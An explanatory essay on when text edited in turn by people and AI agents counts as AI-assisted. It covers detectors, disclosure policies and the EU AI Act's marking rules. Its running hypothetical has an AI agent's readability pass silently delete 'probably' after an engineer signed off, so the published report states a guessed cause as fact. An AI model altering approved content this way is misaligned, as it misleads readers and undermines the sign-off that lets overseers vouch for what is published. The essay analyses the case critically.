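# When a Text Edited in Turn by Humans and AI Counts as AI-Assisted

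## How a text passes between an AI agent and a human editor

In AI-assisted writing, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system produce a text together. In its older form, a person asked a chatbot for a paragraph or a correction and pasted in the answer. Much of the work now goes to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps, such as drafting, checking and revising a document. The agent drafts, a person edits, the agent revises the edited text, and the cycle may repeat. People and agents now write many computer programs in the same way. Whoever publishes the result has to decide whether to disclose that AI took part, and it is hard to say when such a text counts as AI-assisted.

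The simplest label, a yes-or-no "Made with AI", fits badly because it is equally true of a report that an agent wrote from one instruction and a report that a person wrote over a week and then put through an AI spelling check. The label also doesn't show the order of the edits. This matters when a person and an agent take turns editing, because only a person who edits after the agent's final pass has had the chance to see everything that goes out.

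Human involvement can vary widely even for the same kind of text. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, looked at sessions in which people produced a blog post or an article. In the company's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session had a single human prompt, although people were asking for much the same things. The label "AI-assisted" would cover both, and even a count of exchanges would settle little, because someone may have typed only "shorter" in each of the 13 rounds and written none of the text.

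Existing disclosure policies give authors limited help with this. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had a policy on disclosing AI use. Most of those policies borrow closely from four professional societies. Two of the societies set out conditions under which authors must disclose, the other two ask authors to disclose any use, and none specifies which details a disclosure must contain. SIGCOMM, a networking conference, passes on a model sentence in which authors state that they used ChatGPT "to generate sections of this Work". An author could use that sentence without telling readers who revised those sections afterwards.

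### Terms

A text is AI-generated if an AI system produced it and a human supplied at most instructions. It is AI-edited if a human wrote it first and an AI system then altered it. AI-assisted, the loosest term, means that a human and an AI system produced the text together, but the boundaries of this category are disputed. It does not obviously include an agent's draft in which someone moved one comma, or a person's essay in which software fixed one misspelling.

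Researchers define "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" in different ways, so their figures should be read with care. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) count any text that a language model generated or revised as "AI-generated text", including a human essay polished by AI. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. They call a commit AI-assisted if it names a known agent as author or co-author, or if it arrived through an agent's proposal. This includes changes an agent made alone. By this measure, more than a fifth of commits were AI-assisted in 41% of the new projects they examined on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

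*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme that separates human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It also describes another recent scheme with four classes, based on who created a text and who edited it. Even the four-class scheme has no proper class for a text that goes from an agent to a human and back to the agent, because that text has one creator and two editors, one human and one AI.

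Disclosure is any statement that AI took part in making something. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, distinguish it from crediting and attribution. Disclosure reveals a contributor, crediting is a motive for doing so, and attribution is a common method. A writer can therefore disclose an agent's part in a text without crediting it as an author.

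A label is a disclosure that a person can see on or beside the content, such as a line under a headline. Marking is meant for machines and may be metadata in the file or a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. A provenance record is a stored history of who or what made and changed the content. Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's edits, are one form of it. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a company may label everything but keep no provenance record, in which case nobody can check the labels later.

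### The outage report

In a hypothetical case, a water utility has to publish a report on an outage. An AI agent writes the entire first draft, version 1, which is 1,000 words long.

A utility engineer then edits the draft, keeping 700 of the agent's words, dropping the other 300 and writing 250 new ones. The engineer also corrects the stated cause, so the report now describes the outage as "probably caused by a failed valve". The result is version 2, with 950 words, and the engineer signs it off. Sign-off is when a named human approves a particular version.

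Someone then asks the agent to improve readability. The agent replaces 400 words one for one, 300 of its own and 100 of the engineer's. It also deletes the engineer's word "probably". The result, version 3, has 949 words, and the utility publishes it without another check.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's words surviving from version 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 |
| Engineer's words | 0 | 250 | 149 |
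| Agent's new words from the readability edit | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 949 |
| Last to change the text | Agent | Engineer | Agent |
| Signed off | No | Yes | No |

The published report states as fact a cause that the engineer described only as likely. Although the rewording affected 400 words, this change came from deleting a single word. A reader of version 3 cannot see that deletion. If the report carries the engineer's name, it attributes to the engineer a claim the engineer did not make.

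The missing last check is plausible, if software is any guide. On GitHub, a contributor proposes changes in a pull request, which others can inspect before the project merges it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. They found that 84% had either no recorded review or a review by agents only. They add that maintainers may read a change without commenting, so the share that no human looked at is probably lower. A utility may also check its public statements more strictly than a volunteer project checks its code.

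### How common mixed work has become

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of detectors, which are programs that guess from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. The share was 5.8% for government pages, which are perhaps the most similar to the outage report, and 29.5% for pages on .com addresses.

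In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later, using the same web archive and, as one of their two detectors, the same program. The gap is too large for one month to explain. Pew counted pages that AI had likely written or substantially edited, and it used the detector's results without the statistical correction. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes, but a count of AI text clearly depends on what is counted and how. Both figures combine texts that a human and an AI system made together with texts that AI wrote alone.

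AI drafting is easier to trace in code than in other text. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's first draft rose from 17% in March to above 40% in September. These figures cover only the first step in the exchange between agent and editor.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) classified the commits in 3,940 pull requests that four coding agents had opened and popular projects had merged between December 2024 and July 2025. In 54.1% of the pull requests, agents made every commit. The other 45.9% had at least one commit attributed to a person or another automated tool. On average, agents made 78.8% of the commits in a pull request. The true amount of mixing may be smaller, because the study counted ag
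commits with no mark of their origin as human, and because a commit shows who saved a change, not necessarily who wrote it.

Within a single document, mixing looks rarer still. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) covers 1,997 pull requests for software documentation, which is closer to the outage report than program code is. Agents wrote 1,478 of them. Agents alone edited 66.1% of the changed files, humans alone edited 30.2%, and both edited 3.7%. The result may depend on how long researchers follow the files, though. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite other researchers who followed 508 agent-created files and found that humans made 83.2% of all the commits. In software, the full loop of draft, edit and revision is therefore well established across projects but much less so within single documents. All of these commit and file counts predate the jump between March and September 2026.

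### Who needs to know

Readers can seldom work out a text's history from the finished version alone. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote. People who want to know what part AI played in a text therefore depend largely on what the publisher discloses or records.

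According to Fang and colleagues, readers can use a disclosure to judge how far to trust a text, or whether to read it at all. A resident reading the outage report would benefit somewhat from being told that AI helped write it, but more from learning that the sentence about the valve changed after the engineer approved it.

As the engineer's employer, the utility needs to know whether its staff followed its rules and whether the sign-off in its files covers the words it published. A regulator applying a rule, such as the European Union's law on labelling AI content, needs whichever facts that rule depends on.

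Auditors later have to reconstruct what happened. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* that properly auditing a software supply chain, the outside code a program depends on, requires first identifying which contributions came from AI, because AI-written code may contain subtle vulnerabilities. This is difficult because many agents change code under the developer's own name, with no distinguishing mark. In the outage case, an auditor would want all three versions, with the time of each change and the name of the person or agent that made it.

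An overseer is a person, or sometimes another AI system, who must check an agent's work before anyone uses it, and so needs information earlier than any of these people. If the utility had appointed one for version 3, the most useful thing to hand over would have been a list of the 400 rewordings and one deletion made since the sign-off. Few residents would read such a list, and a one-line label might satisfy them, but that label would be of little use to an auditor.

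The proposed tests differ on when AI use should be disclosed. A publisher could go by the amount of AI text in the final version, or by the kind of change the AI system made. It could ask whether a person reviewed the final version and takes responsibility for it, or whether a human counts as the author. It could also disclose what readers expect to be told.

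## Measuring how much of a text came from AI

One possible rule is to count a text as AI-assisted once AI's share of it passes a set figure. A publisher could apply this rule to every text and leave the checking to software. But it would first have to decide what to count, and AI's share of the outage report could be measured in several ways.

The agent was the last to type 800 of the 949 published words, or 84%. Of these, 400 come from its first draft and 400 from the readability edit. But 100 of the 800 replaced the engineer's words, and if the rewording was faithful, they still express what the engineer meant. If those 100 count as the engineer's, the agent's share falls to 700 words, or 74%.

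*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between heterogeneous and homogeneous mixed text. In heterogeneous mixed text, every stretch has a single author, as when a person writes one paragraph and an AI system writes the next. In homogeneous mixed text, editing has entangled the person's contributions with the AI system's. If an AI system replaces every word of a human paragraph with a synonym, no word belongs wholly to either party. The outage report contains both kinds. Counting words works reasonably well for the engineer's 149 untouched words, but much less well for the 100 reworded ones.

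A word count also leaves out instructions. An engineer who dictated the findings in detail and let the agent phrase them would have typed none of the report. Most detection research measures how much an AI system changed. HKU Law's *Ryan Whalen et al on Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) describes a framework that Xie, Qi and colleagues propose for measuring the human contribution instead.

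### Scope, intensity and magnitude

MixDetect, a detector that Bao and colleagues released in September 2026, tries to measure word by word how much of a text came from AI. They trained it on pairs of texts, each made up of a human original and an AI system's version of it.

A program first lines up the two texts. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, it finds runs of words that match exactly and uses them as fixed points. Between these points, where the AI system may have swapped, added or removed words, the program compares words by their meaning in context, using the numerical representations that a language model assigns to them. It chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, allowing each word only one match and keeping the pairs in order.

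Every word in the edited text then has one of three labels. A word carried over from the original is labeled "keep" and has an intensity of 0. A word paired with a different original word is labeled "substitute", and its intensity is 1 minus the similarity of the pair, so a near-synonym with a similarity of 0.9 has an intensity of 0.1. A word without a partner is labeled "insert" and has the maximum intensity of 1. Original words without a partner are deletions, which receive no label because they have no position in the edited text.

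These labels give three figures for the whole text. The editing scope, Q, is the share of words that the AI edit touched. The editing intensity, M, is the average intensity of those words. The magnitude is their product, S = QM. An edit that touches 40 words in 100 at an average intensity of 0.2 has a magnitude of 0.08. So does an edit that touches 10 words in 100 at an average intensity of 0.8, although the first lightly polishes the text and the second rewrites a sentence. Bao and colleagues therefore report Q and M separately.

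The originals are needed only for training. The finished detector takes a single text and predicts, for each word, whether AI edited it and how strongly. On test texts it reached an AUROC of 0.885 for individual words, meaning that it ranks a random edited word above a random unedited one 88.5% of the time. It is much weaker at predicting intensity, with a correlation of only 0.384 between predicted and actual intensity among substituted words. A version trained on human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated texts sorted whole texts into those three classes with a macro-F1 of 0.916. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each class, with 1 as perfect, and averages the scores. On emails, which were absent from the training data, macro-F1 fell to 0.865.

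When a text is edited several times, it also matters whether each edit raises or lowers the score. In every setting Bao and colleagues tried, AI editing of AI-generated text raised S, by an average of 0.03 to 0.16. Human editing of AI-generated text usually lowered it. S fell in 96.8% of passages in a set revised by professional writers, but in only 66.5% of another set, revised by expert editors and scored with the same version of the detector. Human editing of human text left the average almost unchanged, at about 0.011. The outage report's score should therefore fall when the engineer edits it and rise again after the readability edit, though Bao and colleagues did not test these edits in sequence.

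The utility saved all three versions, so it doesn't need the detector's estimate. It can apply the labels to the last pass, with version 2 as the original. The agent substituted 400 of the 949 words, so Q is 42%. Suppose the average intensity was 0.3, a guess for rewording meant to improve readability. The magnitude is then 0.42 × 0.3, or about 13%.

Deleting "probably" adds nothing to any of these figures. If the agent had made only that change, all 949 remaining words would count as "keep" and the magnitude would be zero. If it had instead replaced "probably" with "certainly", the report would still have 950 words and the scope would be one word in 950, or about 0.1%.

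| What is counted in version 3 | Words | Share of 949 |
|---|---|---|
| Words the agent last typed | 800 | 84% |
| Words that began with the agent, reworded or not | 700 | 74% |
| Words changed in the last pass | 400 | 42% |
| The same, weighted by an assumed intensity of 0.3 | 120 | 13% |
| The engineer's words replaced in the last pass | 100 | 11% |
| Deletion of "probably" | 0 | 0% |

A utility could truthfully disclose 84% or 13% for the same report, and residents would probably react differently to each. A rule that sets a percentage but no counting method would let the publisher choose the method.

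### A continuous score and its cut-offs

EditLens gives a text a single score from 0 to 1. To train it, Thai and colleagues took human texts from before 2022 and had language models edit them under 303 different instructions, from correcting the grammar to adding vivid detail. They measured the change by the distance between numerical summaries of the two texts' meaning, and by the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close counterpart in the original. Three people experienced with AI writing compared pairs of edited texts and said which one AI had changed more. They agreed moderately with both measures, at about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

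Like MixDetect's labels, the second measure misses edits that only delete text, because every remaining phrase still has its counterpart. The first measure would show some change, but deleting one adverb from a 950-word report is unlikely to affect it much.

Thai and colleagues then had to decide which distances count as "human" and which as "AI-generated". A distance of 0.03 or less scores 0, a distance of 0.15 or more scores 1, and the score rises linearly in between, so a distance of 0.09 scores 0.5. That score means only that the distance is halfway between the two cut-offs, not that AI wrote half the words. They chose the upper cut-off because it best separated fully AI-generated texts from the most heavily edited ones. They set the lower one by looking at examples and identifying edits "small enough such that the authorship is still entirely human". That judgment about authorship is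 sensible for a comma or a typo, but it goes into the training data before the detector has measured anything.

With further cut-offs for sorting texts into three classes, EditLens classified 90.2% of texts correctly. Like MixDetect, it scored AI-generated text lower after human editing. The average drop was 0.33, and scores fell in 88.9% of documents. The two tools differ on AI edits, the step that turns version 2 into version 3. An AI edit raised the EditLens score of a human text by 0.38 on average but lowered that of an AI-generated text by 0.05, whereas MixDetect's magnitude rose in the same situation. Version 2 is neither purely human nor purely AI-generated, so it is hard to predict whether its EditLens score would rise or fall. A publisher's choice of tool could therefore determine whether the report is rated "more AI" or slightly less after the agent's last pass.

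### Whether editing is diluted generation

Anyone who places texts on a single scale from human to AI assumes that the two ends differ in one respect and that AI-edited text lies between them. Shan, Lee and Hao tested these assumptions in August 2026 in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, using 14 measurable features of style. They compared about 45,000 texts, some written by humans and others generated by eight language models, with 273,420 edited versions of about 1,000 human texts, made by three of those models.

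AI-generated text had a recognisable style, with higher lexical diversity (the variety of different words) and entropy (how evenly a text spreads its use of them) than human writing. These two features remained informative across most models and types of text. Overall, AI editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, whereas a diluted form of generation would be expected to raise both. The largest effect of editing was a sharp drop in the share of content words, a feature that contributed little to recognising AI-generated text. The three editing models also differed, with one raising entropy and the other two lowering it.

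A simple classifier using only these features separated AI-edited from AI-generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, but its AUROC was only 0.80 for separating AI-edited from human text. The stronger version of EditLens scored 0.85 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. Editing therefore leaves traces, but a tool that is good at finding AI-generated text may be poor at finding AI-edited text. Shan and colleagues applied AI editing only to human originals, so their results don't show what happens when a model edits its own earlier draft, as the agent did with 300 words of the outage report.

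A larger share of AI text doesn't always make detection easier. OpAI-Bench (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, starts from human documents and contains nine successive versions of each, with set levels of AI coverage. The versions in the middle were often harder to detect than either the human originals or the heavily edited final versions. Detection depended on the kind of edit and the accumulated revisions as well as the proportion of AI text. A rule with a threshold of, say, 50% would therefore rely on detectors where they may be least reliable.

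### Who wrote first and who edited

Academic policies can also treat two texts with a similar AI share very differently. Many allow authors to polish their own writing with AI without disclosing it, but prohibit students from disguising AI-generated text as their own. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a detector built to tell these cases apart by sorting texts into four classes: human-written, AI-generated, human text polished by AI, and AI text that someone has edited to look human.

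RACE is based on the idea that whoever drafts a text determines the structure of its argument, while an editor mostly changes the wording. It divides a text into clauses and identifies how they relate, such as whether one gives the cause of another or elaborates on it. In the study's data, human writers more often attributed claims to someone or placed events in time, while language models more often elaborated and gave causes. These patterns mostly remained after the other party edited the text.

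With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, RACE recognised 99.0% of human-written texts, 83.6% of AI-polished ones, 74.2% of AI-generated ones and 75.4% of AI texts edited to look human. These results come from one dataset covering four genres. When Li and colleagues trained RACE on three genres and tested it on the fourth, the average recognition rate ranged from 30.8% for creative writing to 76.3% for scientific papers. They recommend checking its results manually before acting on them.

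Li and colleagues would class version 2 of the outage report as "humanized", their term for AI text edited by people, although the engineer was correcting the report, not trying to disguise it. Version 3 still has no class, and they acknowledge that they did not study longer sequences of edits.

### Errors on lightly polished and heavily rewritten text

In practice, many people encounter the share test through a detector that labels a text human or AI. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) examined how such detectors handle lightly polished text. They had five language models polish 300 human texts, either to one of four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", or by changing a set percentage of the words. After discarding versions that strayed too far from the originals, they had a collection of about 14,700 texts, named APT-Eval, and ran twelve detectors on it.

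Many detectors flagged texts that AI had only slightly polished. GLTR, an early detector, flagged 6.8% of the untouched human texts but 40.9% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. After an older model, Llama 2, made extremely minor edits, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts, respectively. More polishing often made little difference. One detector flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing, and another flagged slightly fewer texts when the model was asked to change 75% of the words than when it was asked to change 1%.

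These figures date from February 2025, and newer detectors, such as EditLens and MixDetect, track the degree of polishing more closely. Some of the flags may also not have been errors, since an AI system had edited every polished text. Saha and Feizi count a flag on a minimally polished text as a false alarm because they think the text is still the person's own. That view is reasonable, but whether it is still the person's own is part of what a threshold is supposed to decide. The unequal treatment of texts polished by different models is harder to defend. On average, detectors flagged 46% of the texts polished by Llama 2 but only 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3, so if two students made equally small use of AI, one could be accused and the other not because they had chosen different models.

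At the other extreme, people rewrite AI text heavily. For *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) hired five annotators to edit 250 AI-generated texts, changing words, sentence structure and the order of sentences until more than half of the original was different. An existing detector still identified these texts with high accuracy. It did much worse on AI text rewritten automatically by commercial tools designed to escape detection. The annotators were told to preserve the meaning, so the result is weaker evidence about an engineer who corrects the facts. Still, it suggests that a detector could well classify version 2, which keeps 700 of the agent's words, as AI-generated despite the engineer's work.

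Even a watermark would leave some of this guesswork. An AI system builds a text watermark into its wording as it writes, and the same researchers note that rewording can remove it. If the utility's agent watermarked its output, the engineer's edit would have weakened the watermark and the readability edit might have restored some of it. Finding the watermark in version 3 would be good evidence that the agent wrote part of the report, but failing to find it would not show that the agent wrote none of it. Either way, the watermark would not show what share of the report came from the engineer.

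### Two identical texts with opposite histories

Better detectors would reduce these errors, but some objections to the share test would apply even to a perfect detector. One such objection involves two utilities that publish identical 949-word reports. At the first, an engineer wrote the report and an AI agent corrected one comma, while at the second the roles were reversed.

1. Two texts can be identical although a person wrote nearly all of one and an AI system nearly all of the other.
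2. A measure that takes only the finished text as its input gives identical texts the same score.
3. AI's share of a text depends on how the text came about.
4. So no such measure can be right about AI's share in both cases.

The second premise follows from the nature of such a measure, as the mathematics behind EditLens shows. Thai and colleagues show that the best possible prediction of the amount of change, Δ, from a finished text y is E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y], where X is the unknown original. This is an average over all the originals that could have led to y. It can be a very good estimate for texts of that kind and still be wrong about a particular text.

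The first premise can be true of a text of any length, because an engineer can retype the agent's draft by hand. A count of who last typed each word would then fail too, because it would put AI's share at 0%. Without copying, the premise is plausible for a short notice such as "Water service has resumed in all areas", but it looks weak for long texts, since nobody would arrive at the agent's 949 words by chance.

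If only the words on the page mattered, there would be little reason to disclose AI use as such, whatever its share. A reader who wants to know whether the report is accurate might still take that view and reject the third premise.

I think the argument succeeds against using a detector as the final judge of a single text, and detector developers seem to agree. Bao and colleagues say that MixDetect should not be the sole basis for high-stakes decisions about authorship. The argument doesn't weaken a share calculated from saved versions, like the figures in the table above, as long as the record shows where the words came from and not just who typed them.

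### Repeated paraphrase and the Ship of Theseus

Saved versions don't help with the next objection, which is about what counts as AI's contribution. It resembles the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle in which a crew replaces a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals is left, and philosophers disagree about whether it is still the same ship. If an agent rewords one sentence of the engineer's report without changing its meaning, the report is still the engineer's. If no single rewording changes whose report it is, the agent can reword every sentence this way and the report remains the engineer's, although the agent chose every word. AI's share is then 100% when measured by words and zero when measured by ideas.

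In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested a similar process. They took texts by people and by six language models and had four paraphrasing systems reword each one three times in a row. The rewording changed style far more than content. The researchers then used classifiers to identify the original author. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after the first round, then only to 0.31 and 0.29 after the next two. When they instead counted the paraphrasing model as the author, the first-round drop was about 7% rather than 57%.

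This is useful evidence about how paraphrasing changes style, but it can't show who the author is, because the classifiers' accuracy depended on which answer the researchers had declared correct. The experiment was also less gradual than the ship of Theseus puzzle, in which planks are replaced one at a time. Most of the loss came in the first round, because paraphrasing a whole text replaces much of its wording at once. Tripto and colleagues did not test what happens when a person accepts an agent's rewording of a single sentence.

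Researchers have proposed three ways to assign authorship of a paraphrased text, each for a different purpose. Where content matters most, as in a scientific article, the original writer should remain the author. Where style matters most, as in AI detection, the paraphraser should become the author if the paraphrasing is heavy. Where using a language model has become as ordinary as correcting grammar, both could be credited.

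Content seems the better guide for the outage report, since residents care about the valve and not the prose. That would favour crediting the engineer with the 100 reworded words, which would lower the agent's share from 84% to 74%. But the argument depends on its first step, that each rewording preserves the meaning, and the readability edit changed the meaning when it removed "probably".

### One more word

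The sorites, another ancient puzzle, is named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet heaps exist. Applied to a share threshold, the argument has two premises.

1. A 949-word report with no words from AI is not AI-assisted.
2. If a report with some number of AI words is not AI-assisted, then neither is a report with one more.

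Applying the second premise 949 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a report written entirely by an agent is not AI-assisted. The same reasoning can be used in reverse to argue that a wholly AI-generated report is still AI-generated after a human has replaced every word, one at a time.

Setting any exact threshold means rejecting the second premise at one particular point. If the limit is 50%, a report with 474 AI words out of 949 falls just below it and a report with 475 falls just above. No reader could tell the two reports apart, and it would be odd to say that the 475th AI word made the report AI-assisted.

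Treating words as grains of sand is also a problem because the words in a report aren't interchangeable. Replacing "large" with "big" changes almost nothing, while deleting "probably" changes what the utility asserts about the cause. A single edit can therefore make an important difference, though it need not occur near the threshold.

### Fixing the line by convention

The usual reply to the sorites paradox is that convention can still fix a vague boundary. Nobody becomes fit to vote overnight, yet countries set a voting age because officials need a rule they can apply to everyone in the same way. The exact age is somewhat arbitrary, but 18 is defensible in a way that 40 would not be. A threshold for AI's share of a text could work similarly, even if it doesn't mark a real change in the nature of the text, as long as it serves a purpose and people know where it lies.

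Some detection researchers already take this approach. *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a detector for scientific text, says that mixed texts have no fixed boundary between positive and negative cases, and that users can set the threshold according to how much AI editing they will accept. Thai and colleagues give the example of a professor who permits AI proofreading but not AI-generated essays. That professor needs a high threshold, while a magazine that accepts only unaided writing needs a very low one.

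However, the purpose of the measurement has to be stated, and often it isn't. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that detection research has no common understanding of what counts as harmful use. Researchers often build their own criteria into datasets and methods, sometimes implicitly, and these criteria may have little to do with real needs. A publisher that adopts a detector's default cut-off may therefore be using a convention chosen for another purpose.

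I find the reply convincing as an answer to the sorites, but it doesn't answer the other two arguments. Because identical texts can have different histories, a convention based on AI's share of a text will sometimes misjudge a text unless it relies on saved versions. Because of the paraphrase problem, it must also specify whether reworded sentences count as the person's or the AI system's. Both requirements are feasible. For example, the rule could require a publisher to disclose AI use if the saved versions show that an AI system last typed more than a tenth of the published words. At 84%, the outage report would require disclosure.

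The threshold should probably be low, partly because high ones are easy to get around. Under a 50% limit, the utility could avoid disclosure by adding 652 words of human-written safety advice and contact details to the outage report. The agent's 800 words would then be just under half of the report's 1,601, even though no sentence about the outage had changed.

But even a very low threshold would miss some important edits. Suppose the engineer had written the whole report and the agent had only deleted "probably". AI's share of the published words would be zero, even though the deletion changed the claim about the valve. To catch that edit, a rule would have to be based on how the edit changed the meaning, as a legal test of substantial change is, rather than on how many words it changed.

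## Which AI edits count: standard editing and substantial change

Under a rule based on an edit's effect on the text, an AI system could correct fifty misspellings without the text counting as AI-assisted. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a rule of this kind.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name. Their systems' text, images, audio and video must carry a machine-readable mark so that people can detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. The water utility is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label certain published texts that nobody has reviewed. Article 50(2) therefore determines whether the agent's output needs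 a hidden mark, not whether residents see a label. It is still useful here because its drafters had to decide which AI edits are too minor to matter.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will use them. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

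Under point 59 of the guidelines, an AI system manipulates content when it alters existing content, whether a person or another AI system made it. The result can need a mark even if much of it is human work. Version 1 of the outage report is therefore generated content, and version 3 is manipulated content unless an exception applies. The engineer, not an AI system, produced version 2, so nobody has to add a new mark to it.

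The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems produced before August.

### The two exceptions

The first exception covers AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing. In point 90, the European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content, for instance through small edits to grammar, readability or format. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

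The second exception is for systems that do not substantially alter the input or its semantics (its meaning). Under point 91, an alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated either one. Replacing most of the words could therefore be substantial even if the meaning stays the same, and so could changing a few words in a way that alters the meaning. The guidelines give no percentage, and each case has to be assessed taking the format, medium and style into account.

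Both exceptions depend on what a system did on a particular occasion, not on the type of product. Point 92 makes this explicit for systems that can both write and edit text. A chatbot's provider has to mark essays the chatbot wrote, but not essays in which it only corrected commas.

The Commission illustrates the boundary with two lists of examples, some of which appear here.

| | No mark needed | Mark needed |
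|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling; minor polishing that leaves substance, meaning and style alone; translation | Summaries; paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Sound | Noise reduction that leaves the meaning alone; transcripts of conversations | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Images and video | Removing red-eye; blurring faces; slight lightening or darkening | Replacing a face; removing objects so that the meaning changes; extreme lightening or darkening that changes the message |

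The same operation, such as lightening a photograph, can count as either standard editing or a substantial change, so a provider can't classify an edit just by the tool someone used.

### Translations, summaries and paraphrases

Translation is the hardest item on the exempt list to justify. It replaces every word, so it hardly counts as editing if editing excludes new content. It fits the second exception better because a good translation keeps the meaning, but that exception also rules out substantial changes to the input itself, and none of the original wording is left. The best justification is probably that the Commission wants the rule to protect people from deception and manipulation, and readers of a faithful translation still get what the human author wrote.

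This only works if the translation is faithful. A Spanish translation of version 2 that dropped "probably" would mislead Spanish-speaking residents just as version 3 misleads everyone else. The Commission's entry for polishing includes the condition that the meaning must stay the same, but its entry for translation does not. The general test in point 91 presumably still applies to a mistranslation, though the provider is unlikely to notice one.

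The guidelines also seem to treat translation more strictly for labels than for marks. They list an AI-supported translation of a human-written article among the texts that need no label because a person reviewed them. If translation never counted as manipulation, that review would be unnecessary. So it seems an AI translation of a public report could need no mark from the provider but still need a label from the publisher if nobody checked it.

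Summaries, by contrast, are on the list of changes that need a mark, even when they are accurate. There is a good reason for this, since a summary has to leave things out. A 100-word summary of the outage report could be correct in every sentence and never mention that the cause was uncertain. A system that only copied out ten of the report's sentences could omit the same uncertainty, but its output might not need a mark, because Article 50(2) doesn't cover output that only reproduces or arranges existing content.

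The definitions and the examples differ on when a paraphrase needs a mark. Under the definitions in points 90 and 91, a change to meaning, style *or* intent can be enough. In the list of examples, rewriting needs a mark if it changes style, structure *and* meaning. If an agent makes a stiff report friendlier without changing any facts, the new version probably needs a mark under the definitions, but the example leaves room to argue that it doesn't. The definitions are the safer guide because the examples exist to illustrate them, but a provider that wanted to mark as little as possible could argue otherwise until a court ruled on it.

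Whether style should count at all is also debatable. Few residents would care that an agent changed "commence" to "start" in a notice about their water, but a magazine that pays an essayist for a distinctive voice would care a great deal about such changes. Article 50(2) has to treat both cases alike, because the provider usually can't tell where a text will end up.

### One word against four hundred

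The agent's last pass over the outage report is a good test case because it includes a tiny edit that changes the meaning and a large edit that may leave it unchanged.

Deleting "probably" affects the meaning, so it is not standard editing. It is less obvious that the change is substantial, but it seems to be, because the cause is what residents and the regulator most want to learn from an outage report, and the deletion changed the claim about it. Someone could object that removing one word in 950 can't be a significant manipulation. That objection would be stronger if the agent had instead deleted "about" from a sentence on how many people telephoned the utility.

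The 400 rewordings are harder to classify. They were meant to improve readability, which the Commission includes in standard editing, but it has small edits in mind, and these affected 42% of the words. However, the agent swapped words one for one and kept the structure. If the new words are near-synonyms and the tone is the same, this is probably minor polishing. If together they make a technical report sound chatty, the style has changed and the exception probably no longer applies. Either way, the edits rank in the opposite order from a ranking by word count.

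A test from logic can make "changes the meaning" more precise, although the Commission doesn't prescribe one. An edit preserves the meaning if the old sentence and the new one each follow from the other. Replacing "a large pipe" with "a big pipe" passes this test. Deleting "probably" fails it, because a valve that probably caused an outage may not have caused it, so the new sentence doesn't follow from the old one. A language model can run this check on each pair of sentences, with some errors. The check would miss changes of emphasis. If an agent moved the paragraph about the cause from the top of the report to the bottom, every sentence would pass.

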